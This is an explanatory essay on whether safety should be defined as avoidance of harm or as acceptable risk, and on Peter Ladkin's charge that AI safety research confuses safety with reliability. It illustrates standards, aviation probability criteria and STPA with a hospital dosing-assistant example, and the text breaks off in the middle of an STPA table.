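# Safety as avoidance of harm or as acceptable risk, and its confusion with reliability in AI

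## The dispute and the terms it uses

In engineering, "safety" has two competing definitions. Most international standards use a risk-based definition, under which a system is safe when the harm it might do is improbable or mild enough for people to accept. Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson of MIT and Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld, prefer a harm-based definition, under which a system is safe when it is free from harm or loss, and risk is at most a tool for achieving this. Under either definition, safety is different from reliability, which is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Ladkin suspects that people who work on "AI safety" often mean reliability.

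He raised that suspicion on 10 November 2018, on a mailing list for specialists in system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and setting. A subscriber had posted a link to an AI researcher's website. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, quoted the researcher's summary of the subject, which divided the work into short, medium and long term. The short-term topics were data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from), training set inference (working out from a model what data it learned from), models that nobody can interpret, and undesirable bias. The medium-term topics concerned more powerful and more widely used systems, and covered how to specify and supervise learning from rewards, prevent unwanted side effects, have systems behave safely in situations unlike their training, and keep them under human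 control. The long-term work was theoretical and dealt with superintelligence, particularly how to align such a system with human values and keep it aligned while it improves itself.

Ladkin objected that nothing connected these topics to harm to people, things or the environment, "avoidance of which is the usual definition of safety". He went on, "I wonder, are they really talking about reliability?" He added that people in his field had been pointing out the confusion between safety and reliability for three decades. The researcher had used the phrase "safety risks" twice in the passage, but had not said who might get hurt, or how.

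The subject came up again thirteen months later, when Bruce Hunter recommended to the list a page of AI safety resources that includes records of AI failures. Ladkin replied on 17 December 2019 that "AI safety" people do not mean by safety what the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) means by it, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. He also disagreed with the IEC's definition, though it is a standard in his own profession. He called it "too indirect", because he thinks the idea of risk arises out of the idea of safety and not the other way around, and suggested "The (analysis and) avoidance of harm" instead. The AI people, he wrote, "seem to mix this up with reliability at times". He made this charge fairly mildly both times, as a question in 2018 and with the qualifier "at times" in 2019.

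### The terms

According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although each has its own meaning in the field it comes from. An example can help distinguish the terms. Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes a drug dose. A doctor approves the dose and a nurse gives it.

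*Harm* is injury, death, damage to property or the environment, or another setback that people have reason to avoid. A patient who bleeds after receiving ten times the right dose of a blood thinner has suffered harm. Definitions differ in what they count as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that limits harm to physical injury or damage to persons. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards that is better known as Guide 51, adds damage to property and the environment. Ladkin's glossary, *Definitions and Terminology* (2017), also includes any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider deleterious.

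A *loss* is any outcome that the people concerned have declared unacceptable. The hospital may count a leak of patient records or a day when the pharmacy cannot dispense as a loss, even if no patient is physically harmed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines an *accident* as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. The overdose that made the patient bleed was an accident, but an overdose that the nurse notices at the bedside and does not give is not one, because it causes no loss.

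A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. Once the tenfold dose is approved in the chart, the hospital is in a hazardous state, even if an alert nurse catches the error or a robust patient is unharmed by it. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives nearly the same example: the wrong medication does not always hurt anyone, but it sometimes could, so the hospital has to control it, and looking only at the occasions when it did no damage does not solve the problem. ISO 26262 uses "hazard" more narrowly, requiring the source of harm to be malfunctioning behaviour.

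A *failure* is an event in which a system or part does not perform its required function. If the assistant crashes and shows no dose, it has failed, but the doctor can look the dose up in a table and usually nobody is in danger. If the designers never required the assistant to consider kidney function, it might propose the standard dose for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. This would be a hazard without a failure, because every part would have done what its designers required. Ladkin makes the same point about cars in *What is System Safety?*, also from 2017. A fuel-injection fault may reduce the engine's power without endangering anyone, while a car going too fast for the conditions is dangerous even if nothing is broken. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this vocabulary to AI, repeats Leveson's observation that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

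*Risk* is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Engineers often calculate it as expected harm. They multiply the probability *p* of each harmful outcome by a number *s* for its severity and add up the results.

risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

Suppose that one proposed dose in 10,000 keeps a patient in hospital for an extra day and one in a million kills, and that the hospital scores the extra day as 1 and a death as 10,000. The expected harm per proposal is then 0.0001 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.0101, nearly all of it from the rare deaths. If the hospital scored a death as 100, the two outcomes would contribute equally. The expected harm therefore depends on a judgement about severity as well as on the probabilities. In his glossary, Ladkin traces this notion of risk to a paper that Abraham de Moivre wrote for the Royal Society in 1711. He also warns that different kinds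 of harm need not be put on one scale, since risk can be a list with separate entries for deaths, property damage and so on.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats accidents as control problems. It makes risk depend on how strongly a system's controls enforce its *safety constraints*, rather than on probabilities. Safety constraints are limits on behaviour that the system must respect whatever its task. A hard ceiling on the dose that any order can contain would be one example.

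*Acceptable risk* is risk that people judge low enough to bear in a given context. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and base the level on the current values of society. The hospital might accept the figure of 0.0101 if, say, its doctors did worse without the assistant.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. If the assistant has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving every answer on time and to specification throughout a twelve-hour shift, its reliability for that shift is 99.9 per cent. The case of the patient with bad kidneys does not lower this figure, because she got the specified dose.

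It is understandable that people confuse safety with reliability, because safety standards themselves use reliability. The general standard for safety-related electronics is IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). One of its central quantities is "safety integrity", the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under the stated conditions within a stated period. *Integrity*, another of Ladkin's chapters, reproduces the clause along with a note that the definition "focuses on the reliability of the safety-related systems". But it covers only the reliability of functions already chosen because they prevent harm. In the hospital example, safety integrity would be the probability that the dose ceiling works when it receives an excessive order. That probability bears on safety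 because of the earlier analysis of how patients could come to harm. No such analysis supports the probability that the assistant as a whole meets its specification.

### Two families of definition

The definitions of safety themselves are short.

| Source | Wording | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, in the wording Ladkin gave in his reply to Hunter | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | risk |
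| Guide 51, from ISO/IEC | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | risk |
| ISO 26262, from Koopman and Widen | "absence of unreasonable risk" | risk |
| Leveson in 2011, from *Engineering a Safer World* | "Freedom from accidents (loss events)" | loss |
| Leveson in 2026 | "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders" | loss |
| Ladkin in 2019, from his reply to Hunter | "The (analysis and) avoidance of harm" | harm |

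The standards' definitions of safety differ mainly in the adjective they apply to risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which safety is freedom from risk that is "unacceptable", "not tolerable" or "unreasonable". All of these definitions include harm, because it is part of the definition of risk. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 mentioned harm explicitly, defining safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

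The two families of definitions differ on what people may call safe. Under the risk-based definition, the hospital can still call its assistant safe after a patient dies of a wrong dose, provided that such deaths do not exceed the rate it accepted. Under the harm-based definition, that death alone shows that the assistant, as the hospital used it, was not safe. ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes that many people understand the word in something like the harm-based sense, but calls it "a misunderstanding" to take "safe" as protected from all hazards. It advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

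Leveson's newer wording also uses "unacceptable", but applies it to losses. Stakeholders decide which outcomes they will not accept, whereas under the standards they decide how much risk of an outcome they will accept. She grants that some fields and countries define safety by the acceptable risk of a specific loss. Her own view has been steady, and lecture notes by Chris Johnson of Glasgow quote her earlier definition, "Freedom from accidents or losses". Ladkin's view has changed, or at least wavered. His 2017 glossary defines safety as "The contrary of risk", so that less risk means more safety, but the first section of *What is System Safety?* is headed "Safety is About Avoiding Damage".

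Practitioners do not agree either. For *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) asked 518 people the question in the title, and no single definition emerged. About half the respondents were safety professionals, and most worked in construction, utilities or oil and gas. "Risk" was the most frequent word they counted, and "harm" was fourth. The respondents were volunteers, mainly from North America, so the ranking may not hold for the whole profession, but both words are plainly in everyday use.

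### Two separate questions

Ladkin's posts do not separate two questions: whether safety needs the concept of risk, and whether people who discuss AI mistake reliability for safety. An answer to one does not settle the other, as Ladkin's own position in 2018 shows. On the day of his first post, Morgan (2018), in *AI and safety*, objected that engineers would only learn to handle AI in critical systems by gathering experience of what goes wrong. Ladkin answered that IEC 61508 offers another way. Engineers have to show whether putting a neural network into a specific functional pathway of a system poses an acceptable risk. They can go ahead if it does; otherwise they must remove the network or mitigate the risk by other means. He wrote that these options concern safety "but not (or not much) reliability". So in 2018 he was relying on the test of acceptable risk whose foundation he would reject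 a year later, and his complaint about reliability did not depend on rejecting that foundation.

The hospital example shows why. Managers who hold the risk-based definition will ask how often wrong doses will hurt patients, how badly, and whether that risk is low enough. Managers who hold the harm-based definition will ask how a wrong dose could reach a patient and whether anyone has closed those routes. A supplier who replies that the assistant is 99.9 per cent reliable has not answered either set of questions. Someone could also accept Ladkin's definition of safety as the avoidance of harm but disagree with him about AI research, because they think that keeping powerful systems under control, which was on the researcher's list, is central to avoiding harm.

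Part of the trouble is that "AI safety" is also the name of a research field whose concerns are wider than the safety of any particular product. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has expanded beyond its baseline meaning in safety science to include both less severe phenomena and new kinds of phenomena. Habli's own definition, in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, stays close to that baseline, since it is based on risk and refers to harm. A person can work in the field on interpretability or bias without claiming that any system is safe to use, and Ladkin's complaint against such a person is mostly about a label. The complaint has more force against someone who offers a model's accuracy or consistency as evidence that a hospital can safely rely on it.

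## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Even a correct dose of a blood thinner can make a patient bleed. The hospital cannot remove that possibility by buying a better assistant, or by having doctors look doses up in a table instead. If "safe" meant free from all possible harm, no drug treatment would be safe. In Guide 51, ISO/IEC likewise hold that every product contains hazards and therefore leaves some *residual risk*, the risk that remains after people have taken measures against it. Habli also bases his definition on risk because "complete avoidance of harm is rarely feasible".

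A usable definition also has to let the hospital make comparisons. Suppose the supplier halves the number of lethal errors. Under an all-or-nothing definition, the assistant is just as unsafe as before, though patients have benefited greatly. Such a definition also gives engineers no point at which to stop adding safeguards. They can always add another confirmation screen, but each one takes up a nurse's time, and enough of them will delay medicine that patients need urgently. ISO/IEC warn standards writers about measures that reduce one risk but create another that is intolerable.

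A harm-based definition still depends on risk even if it treats freedom from harm as an ideal that systems approach more or less closely. Judging how close a system has come requires considering how often it hurts people and how badly, which is what engineers mean by risk.

### From harm to safety

ISO/IEC's definitions form a chain, from harm and hazard through risk and tolerable risk to safety. Two other terms come between hazard and risk: a *hazardous situation*, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a *hazardous event*, which can cause harm. Because each term depends on earlier ones, widening or narrowing the definition of "harm" also changes which systems count as safe.

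Other standards use the same chain of definitions but define its terms differently. The table draws on IEC (2004), a basic guide to IEC 61508, and on the definitions that Koopman and Widen collected from vehicle standards.

| Standard | Sources of harm | What people judge | Harm to whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Any hazard, in intended use or foreseeable misuse | Each hazard | People, property, the environment |
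| IEC 61508 | Equipment that does not respond correctly to its inputs | Each safety function | People, directly or through damage to property or the environment (2004 guide) |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning behaviour | Each hazard, in usual practice | People |
| UL 4600 | Any loss event | The whole vehicle | People, animals, property, the environment |

IEC 61508 deals with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that switches off an overheating motor is an example. Heat-resistant insulation may protect people from the same hazard, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

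ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. If a car's designers didn't plan for people who cross the road away from a crossing, the standard doesn't cover the danger to those people. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers incomplete specifications like this one and technical limits such as a sensor's range.

Whether a car counts as safe can also depend on whether its hazards are judged one at a time or together. According to Koopman and Widen, who want a wider definition of safety that includes legal and ethical constraints, carmakers usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk and then call the car safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. A car with 200 hazards, each just under the limit, would pass even though its total risk was nearly 200 times the limit. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, applies the test to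 the whole vehicle and highly recommends adding up the risks.

Working from hazards can also miss some accidents. Ladkin (1998) showed this with a model of three objects that change state at random, two of them forming a system and the third its environment. One combination of states counted as a loss. He used Leveson's definition of a hazard at the time, a system state that inevitably leads to an accident when conditions in the environment are bad enough, and worked out every path to the loss. The probability of loss was 49/162, or about 30 per cent, but the probability of reaching it through a hazard was only 5/81, or about 6 per cent. On the other paths, the system went directly to the loss from a state that did not count as a hazard. A real car is very different from this model, and a looser definition of hazard would include more of the paths. But Ladkin argued that such a definition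 might include every state from which an accident is possible, which would not help engineers decide where to look.

### An assessment step by step

ISO/IEC give a procedure for reducing risk to a tolerable level, which the hospital could follow with its dosing assistant. The first step is to identify the people affected, including vulnerable ones such as children, and how they will use the product. This includes *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the supplier does not intend but which results from predictable human behaviour, such as a tired doctor approving proposals without reading them. The hospital would then list the hazards: the assistant might propose ten times the right dose, overlook a patient's weak kidneys or read the wrong patient's record.

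For each hazard, the hospital estimates the severity and probability of the harm. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose one proposal in 100 is for a drug that kills at ten times the right dose. The assistant makes a tenfold error in one in 1,000 of those proposals, and one in 100 of those errors gets past both the doctor and the nurse. One patient then dies per 100 × 1,000 × 100 proposals, or one per 10 million.

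Suppose a different hazard causes a minor injury once in 100,000 uses. To compare the two hazards, the hospital can calculate the expected harm of each per use (De Moivre's measure of risk) and multiply it by the number of uses in a year.

Suppose the assistant makes a million proposals a year, and the hospital scores a minor injury as 1 unit and a death as 100.

minor injuries: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 = 10 units a year

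deaths: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 100 = 10 units a year

The hospital can expect ten minor injuries every year and one death every ten years, and on this scale they come out equal.

The hospital need not treat the two risks as equal when it decides what to accept. It may set a separate limit for each, say one minor injury in 10,000 uses and one death in 100 million. Under these limits, the minor injuries are ten times rarer than they need to be, but the deaths are ten times too frequent. One reason for separate limits is that nobody can compensate a dead patient, so the hospital may refuse to let fewer minor injuries make up for extra deaths. Another is that the score of 100 was only a judgement about how much worse a death is, and the hospital may not want to rely on it so heavily. Ladkin warns in *Definitions and Terminology* that averages can mislead when rare, extreme events matter most.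 The hospital will also find out within a year or two whether its estimate of minor injuries was right, but its estimate of deaths could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

The risk of death exceeds its limit, so the hospital has to reduce it. ISO/IEC rank the possible measures and put inherently safe design first, so the designers might stop the assistant from proposing doses of that drug at all. If this is not reasonable, they add guards, such as a separate dose ceiling that blocks excessive orders. Information for users, such as a warning on the screen, comes last, because people may not follow it. To bring deaths down from one in 10 million uses to one in 100 million, the ceiling must stop at least nine in ten of the lethal orders that the doctor and nurse would miss. The hospital then repeats the assessment, because the ceiling might harm a patient who needs an unusually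 large dose. Once every risk is within its limit, the hospital stops adding measures and accepts the remaining risk.

IEC works through a similar case, a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must cut out and a brake must stop the blade within a second. The risk assessment determines how dependable this response must be, based on whether the blade would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In IEC's example, the response must meet safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four levels.

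### One in a billion

Civil aviation has had numerical criteria for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by the severity of their effects and sets a limit for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Must be no more frequent than | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
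| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. Ladkin explained in 1998 that the classes are based on the total hours a fleet is expected to fly. Regulators assumed about 200 aircraft of one type, each flying 50,000 hours, for a total of 10 million hours. A failure with a probability of one in 10 million per hour would happen about once in the life of the fleet, while one with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 1 per cent chance of happening. By 1998 fleets were flying roughly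 ten times as many hours, which raised that chance to about 10 per cent.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to a standard from the 1960s that British regulators applied to Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that catastrophic failures of Concorde's systems should together happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard to show this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. Carmakers who judge each hazard separately do not derive its limit from one for the whole vehicle in this way.

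The FAA does not rely on probability figures alone. It requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not consider a calculated probability of one in a billion enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also says that the figures are not targets for accident rates. So even in the field with the most exact criteria, acceptable risk depends partly on engineering judgement.

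### The test applied to AI

Ladkin proposed in 2018 that engineers should install a neural network only if it posed an acceptable risk, and he had the aviation criterion in mind. He described an experiment by NASA and Boeing, who flew an MD-11 airliner with a neural network in its flight controls. The experiment followed a 1989 accident in which a United Airlines crew lost the use of all their control surfaces and tried to land at Sioux City by varying the thrust of two engines. In the MD-11, the pilot moved the control column as usual, and the system turned the commands into differences in thrust. The experiment succeeded, but Ladkin summarized the research as showing that networks trained in advance were "maybe" admissible, if engineers could master the mathematics of their stability, and that networks that keep learning in operation were not. Airworthiness rules require engineers to show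 a risk of around one in a billion for control systems, and he held that nobody could show this for a network that was still learning.

This example shows the value of the risk-based definition, whether or not anybody can know such small probabilities. The definition gave Ladkin a definite answer, which differed between kinds of network and did not depend on whether a demonstration had gone well. The IEC has drafted a third edition of the definitions in the standard he cited, IEC 61508, and the draft includes terms for artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

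Ladkin's *Definitions and Terminology* defines safety as the contrary of risk, which ties the two together even more closely than the standards do. In his example, a person's chance of dying on German roads was roughly 1 in 15,000 a year, so one could express safety as 14,999 in 15,000 a year. The definition sets no threshold, so people can decide separately whether that degree of safety is enough. Ladkin admitted that the definition is not always this easy to apply. He could state the risk of airline travel as a chance of dying per flight, but he was unsure what the matching unit of safety would be.

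Habli's definition of AI safety does have a threshold: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first six words are the same as in ISO/IEC (1990), the first edition of Guide 51. He traces the idea to William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk. The word "use" matters because he treats safety as a property of the whole system in its setting. For example, a car might misread a "slow down" sign in fog, and engineers can estimate how that hazard would lead to a crash. Such estimates are much harder for a general-purpose language model, because its developers often avoid specifying a purpose, and a hospital that adopts it may lack the access to the model and its training data needed to judge how likely harm is. Habli adds that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so engineers should say how confident they are. He suggests they do so in a *safety case*,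 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

### Who decides what is acceptable

One objection is that "acceptable" hides a value judgement. A hospital that accepts one death per 100 million uses of its AI assistant, and therefore calls it safe, has made a moral decision. Patients who are told only that the assistant is safe will not know about that decision.

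Defenders of the definition can reply that somebody has to make this decision anyway. Engineers who never mention acceptable risk still decide at some point that another check is not worth the trouble, and they may not notice that they have accepted a risk on behalf of patients. If the hospital writes down its limit of one death in 100 million uses, patients and regulators can see the number and argue about it. ISO/IEC openly list what goes into such a limit, including the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost effectiveness. They also want people to review the limit when advances in technology or knowledge make further improvements affordable.

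Habli thinks acceptability is a social question, not a technical one. Engineers have to ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and in what context. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in the decision and to hear about the benefits as well as the risks. This would be hard for the hospital to meet, since patients don't usually get a say in the error rates of its software.

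The reply therefore works only if someone states the limit and the people at risk can challenge it. The standards do not guarantee either. UL says that its standard UL 4600 sets no acceptable risk levels and no pass/fail criteria. As Koopman and Widen point out, whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means for the vehicle, and this may well be the manufacturer. An assessor can read the manufacturer's reasoning in the safety case, which is better than no record of it, but passengers and pedestrians may never see it.

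### Relative and absolute safety in driving rules

Lawmakers do not always have acceptable risk in mind when they write about safety. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, by Nolte and colleagues, examines UN, EU, German and British rules for automated vehicles. It calls a notion of safety *absolute* if it assumes no risk at all, and *relative* if it includes some criterion for accepting risk. Engineers generally use the relative notion, but the absolute one is common elsewhere. Ballantine's Law Dictionary, for instance, defines "safe" as "out of harm's way".

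The UN and EU rules in the review set a relative threshold, treating a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver, although neither defines "risk" or "safety". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 similarly requires vehicles to travel to an "acceptably safe standard", at least equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers.

Germany's 2022 ordinance on automated vehicles mixes the notions of safety as the absence of harm and as acceptable risk. One paragraph obliges authorities to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would prohibit automated vehicles, which the government is very unlikely to have intended in an ordinance about how to grant permits. Another paragraph allows the vehicles to operate in an area if they do not significantly endanger people beyond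 the general risk typical of local traffic. An annex on testing goes further and calls for evidence that they are safer than vehicles with human drivers. A car exactly as safe as one with a human driver would meet the local traffic standard but not the annex's, and it would lose its permit under the literal reading of the revocation paragraph.

Nolte and colleagues argue that this puts developers in a difficult legal position. A car that drives too cautiously provides less mobility, which is its main purpose, so developers must balance safety against mobility, but absolute wording seems to forbid any balance. Nolte and colleagues assume, as the standards do, that some risk always remains. Someone who defines safety as the avoidance of harm might defend the strict wording as a statement of the law's purpose. That defence would not resolve the conflict between "as good as" and "better than"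 a human driver, which leaves manufacturers unsure what they have to prove.

More recent international rules keep the relative notion of safety. UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. The January draft also required the systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Earlier UN and EU rules used the same benchmark, but Nolte and colleagues found that, without a definition of safety, it was unclear how manufacturers should account for anything beyond accident statistics.

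## Safety as the avoidance of harm

The risk-based definition lets people call a product safe even after it has killed someone. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, retells a story that shows how odd this can sound. A failed baggage door brought down a DC-10 near Paris after the same kind of door had already failed at Windsor, Ontario. When a documentary maker asked the head of the FAA how he could still consider the door safe, he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

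Leveson's definition rules out that answer. In her 1995 wording, which Ladkin quoted in 1998, safety is freedom from accidents or losses, and an accident must cause at least "a specified level of loss". This threshold applies to the severity of a loss, not its probability, so a hospital may exclude bruises as too slight but must count deaths however rare they are. A slide in Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* gives the shorter definition "Absence of losses".

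In her 2026 version, Leveson lets stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. Her goal is to eliminate, mitigate or control the hazards that can lead to those losses. She says her approach does not emphasise a probabilistic definition of risk, which stops short of rejecting probability. Her main target in that paper is Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who proposed defining safety as having as many things as possible go right. Leveson objects that almost anything can go right. For example, patients may enjoy their meals, or a chemical plant may meet its daily quota while it poisons the neighbourhood. Defining safety as freedom from losses requires people to specify which losses they mean.

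### Ladkin's case against starting from risk

Ladkin gave only brief reasons for his claim that risk arises out of safety in his 2019 reply to Hunter. He may mean that people notice what hurts them and try to avoid it long before they count how often it happens. A parent who grabs a child at the kerb is keeping the child safe without needing a theory of probability. Anyone who calculates a risk must also have already decided which outcomes are harmful.

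That shows that the idea of harm comes before the idea of risk, as it does in the standards, whose chain of definitions starts with harm. But it doesn't show that the idea of safety comes before the idea of risk. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has avoided harm, but he did not drive safely, because he could easily have killed someone. Safety therefore concerns possible harm as well as actual harm. Ladkin could accept this, since the parent knows that a car might come without knowing how likely it is. But a meteorite might hit a sober driver, and nobody calls his driving unsafe for that reason. The everyday idea of safety therefore seems to include a rough sense of likelihood, even if it doesn't include numbers.

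A better argument for keeping safety apart from acceptable risk starts with a patient who will certainly die without an operation that kills one patient in five. She may reasonably accept that risk, but the operation is still dangerous. The benefit to her affects whether the risk is acceptable, not how dangerous the surgery is. If "safe" meant free from unacceptable risk, her operation would be safe. A defender of the standards can answer that the standards refer to the risk society tolerates from a whole class of products, not the risk one desperate patient would accept. That helps with the example, but society also weighs benefits and costs when it sets a limit, so safety is still mixed with acceptability.

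Ladkin also objected to building a straightforward concept on "such a complex intellectual structure" as risk. An indirect definition can still be a good one. Chemists define acids by how they exchange protons or electrons, which is less direct than "sour and corrosive" but more useful. In practice, though, each extra term in a definition of safety gives drafters of a standard another way to narrow what "safety" covers, as ISO 26262 does by restricting hazards to malfunctions. Defining safety as the avoidance of harm leaves readers only one term to check, although drafters can still narrow "harm".

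Defining safety by a double negation can also set a low standard. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, says that "absence of unreasonable risk" means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and that acceptable safety requires more. He illustrates the difference by asking his audience whether they would want to eat poison, something non-toxic or something edible.

Ladkin's remaining complaint, that IEC standards had more than one definition of "risk" for many years, is weaker. By his own account, the IEC resolved this between 2013 and 2017, before he wrote. He did expect a new ambiguity from cybersecurity, where he thinks nobody can measure the probability of an attack. The definition of "harm" also varies between standards.

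### A bound on a probability and a claim about every state

If safety concerns what could happen, a claim that something is safe has a different logical form from a claim about its risk. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a score for how well a model sorts cases), a risk claim puts an upper limit on a probability, while a safety claim is that none of the states the analysts have foreseen leads to a loss.

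risk claim: P(loss) ≤ ε

safety claim: for every foreseen state of the system and its environment, no loss follows

Here ε is the accepted rate, such as the hospital's limit of one death in 100 million uses of its dosing assistant.

At a million proposals a year, a hospital that exactly met its limit would have about a 1 per cent chance of a death in any given year. A death in the first year would be a good reason to doubt the estimate, but it would not contradict it. If the hospital had instead claimed that no order above the dose ceiling could ever reach a patient, a single such order reaching a patient would refute the claim.

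No number of years without an accident can prove that a medical machine will never cause harm, because the next patient may present a combination of circumstances that has not occurred before. Leveson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with changes in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose.

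The word "foreseen" makes the safety claim weaker than it looks. A hospital that had never considered patients with weak kidneys could truthfully say that no foreseen state leads to a loss. If such a patient died, the death would expose a gap in the analysis without strictly refuting the claim. *Unsafe at any AUC* concedes that an analysis is valid only within its own frame, and warns that people are more likely to mistake passing the analysis for being safe when the frame is more detailed. Ladkin used the three-object model to make a related point, that a list of hazards can miss some accidents.

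Elsewhere, *Unsafe at any AUC* calls a system that causes harm unsafe however well it performs, and makes no exception for harm that nobody foresaw. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what engineers may claim beforehand and the second is about what happened, because an engineer can have good reason to claim that a system is safe and still turn out to be wrong.

Someone who prefers to think in terms of risk can translate the safety claim into probabilities. Let M stand for the world staying within the analysts' assumptions. Then:

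P(loss) = P(loss and M) + P(loss and not M) ≤ P(loss and M) + P(not M)

If the safety claim is true, the first term on the right is zero, so the probability of a loss is no greater than the probability that an assumption fails. The remaining risk lies in the assumptions, for example that nurses never give a dose from a handwritten note. The hospital still has to ask how far it can trust those assumptions.

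The two approaches also differ in what they aim for. *Unsafe at any AUC* compares safety engineering with *site reliability engineering*, which large software companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If failures exceed the budget, the company delays new features. This works well for a website, but it would be wrong to give a hospital ward a yearly budget of overdoses that it was free to use up. Careful users of the risk-based definition, such as the FAA, would not do this either, so the criticism applies mainly to people who stop trying to reduce harm once they are under the limit.

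### STPA on the dosing assistant

Leveson accompanies her definition with a practical method. In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she recalls becoming discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She responded by developing a new theory of accidents and, based on it, a method called *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA. Like other hazard analyses, STPA aims to identify the scenarios that lead to hazards and losses so that people can eliminate or control them, according to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013). Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail, while STPA looks for ways in which people or machines might lose control of a process, including ways that involve no failure.

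*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, modeling who controls what, identifying unsafe commands, and working out how those commands could come about.

The hospital first names the losses it wants to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for the method, defines a loss broadly: it "involves something of value to stakeholders" (quoted by Eclipse, an open-source software foundation). The hospital then draws a boundary around the system, which here includes the assistant, the staff and the patient's chart. Next, it lists the states of this system that could lead to a loss and turns each into a constraint.

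| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies or is injured | The chart holds an approved dose that is too large for this patient | No approved dose may be larger than this patient can tolerate |
| A patient dies or is injured | A patient who needs the drug has no approved order for it | Every patient who needs the drug must have an order in time |
| Patient records leak | Someone without permission can open a record | Only staff treating the patient may open the record |

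The second step is to map who controls what. The assistant proposes a dose to the doctor, the doctor approves an order for the nurse, and the nurse gives the drug. Information comes back through blood tests, the chart and what the nurse sees at the bedside. Above them, managers set the staffing and the rules, and the supplier updates the software.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command on the map could be unsafe. Thomas lists four ways, and each leads to a requirement. The next table applies them to one command, the assistant's proposal of a blood thinner.

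| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it | A patient with a clot needs the drug, but the screen stays blank | Propose a dose or alert the doctor whenever a patient needs the drug |
| The assistant gives it | The patient has weak kidneys and the assistant proposes the standard dose | Do not propose the standard dose if kidney function is below a set level |
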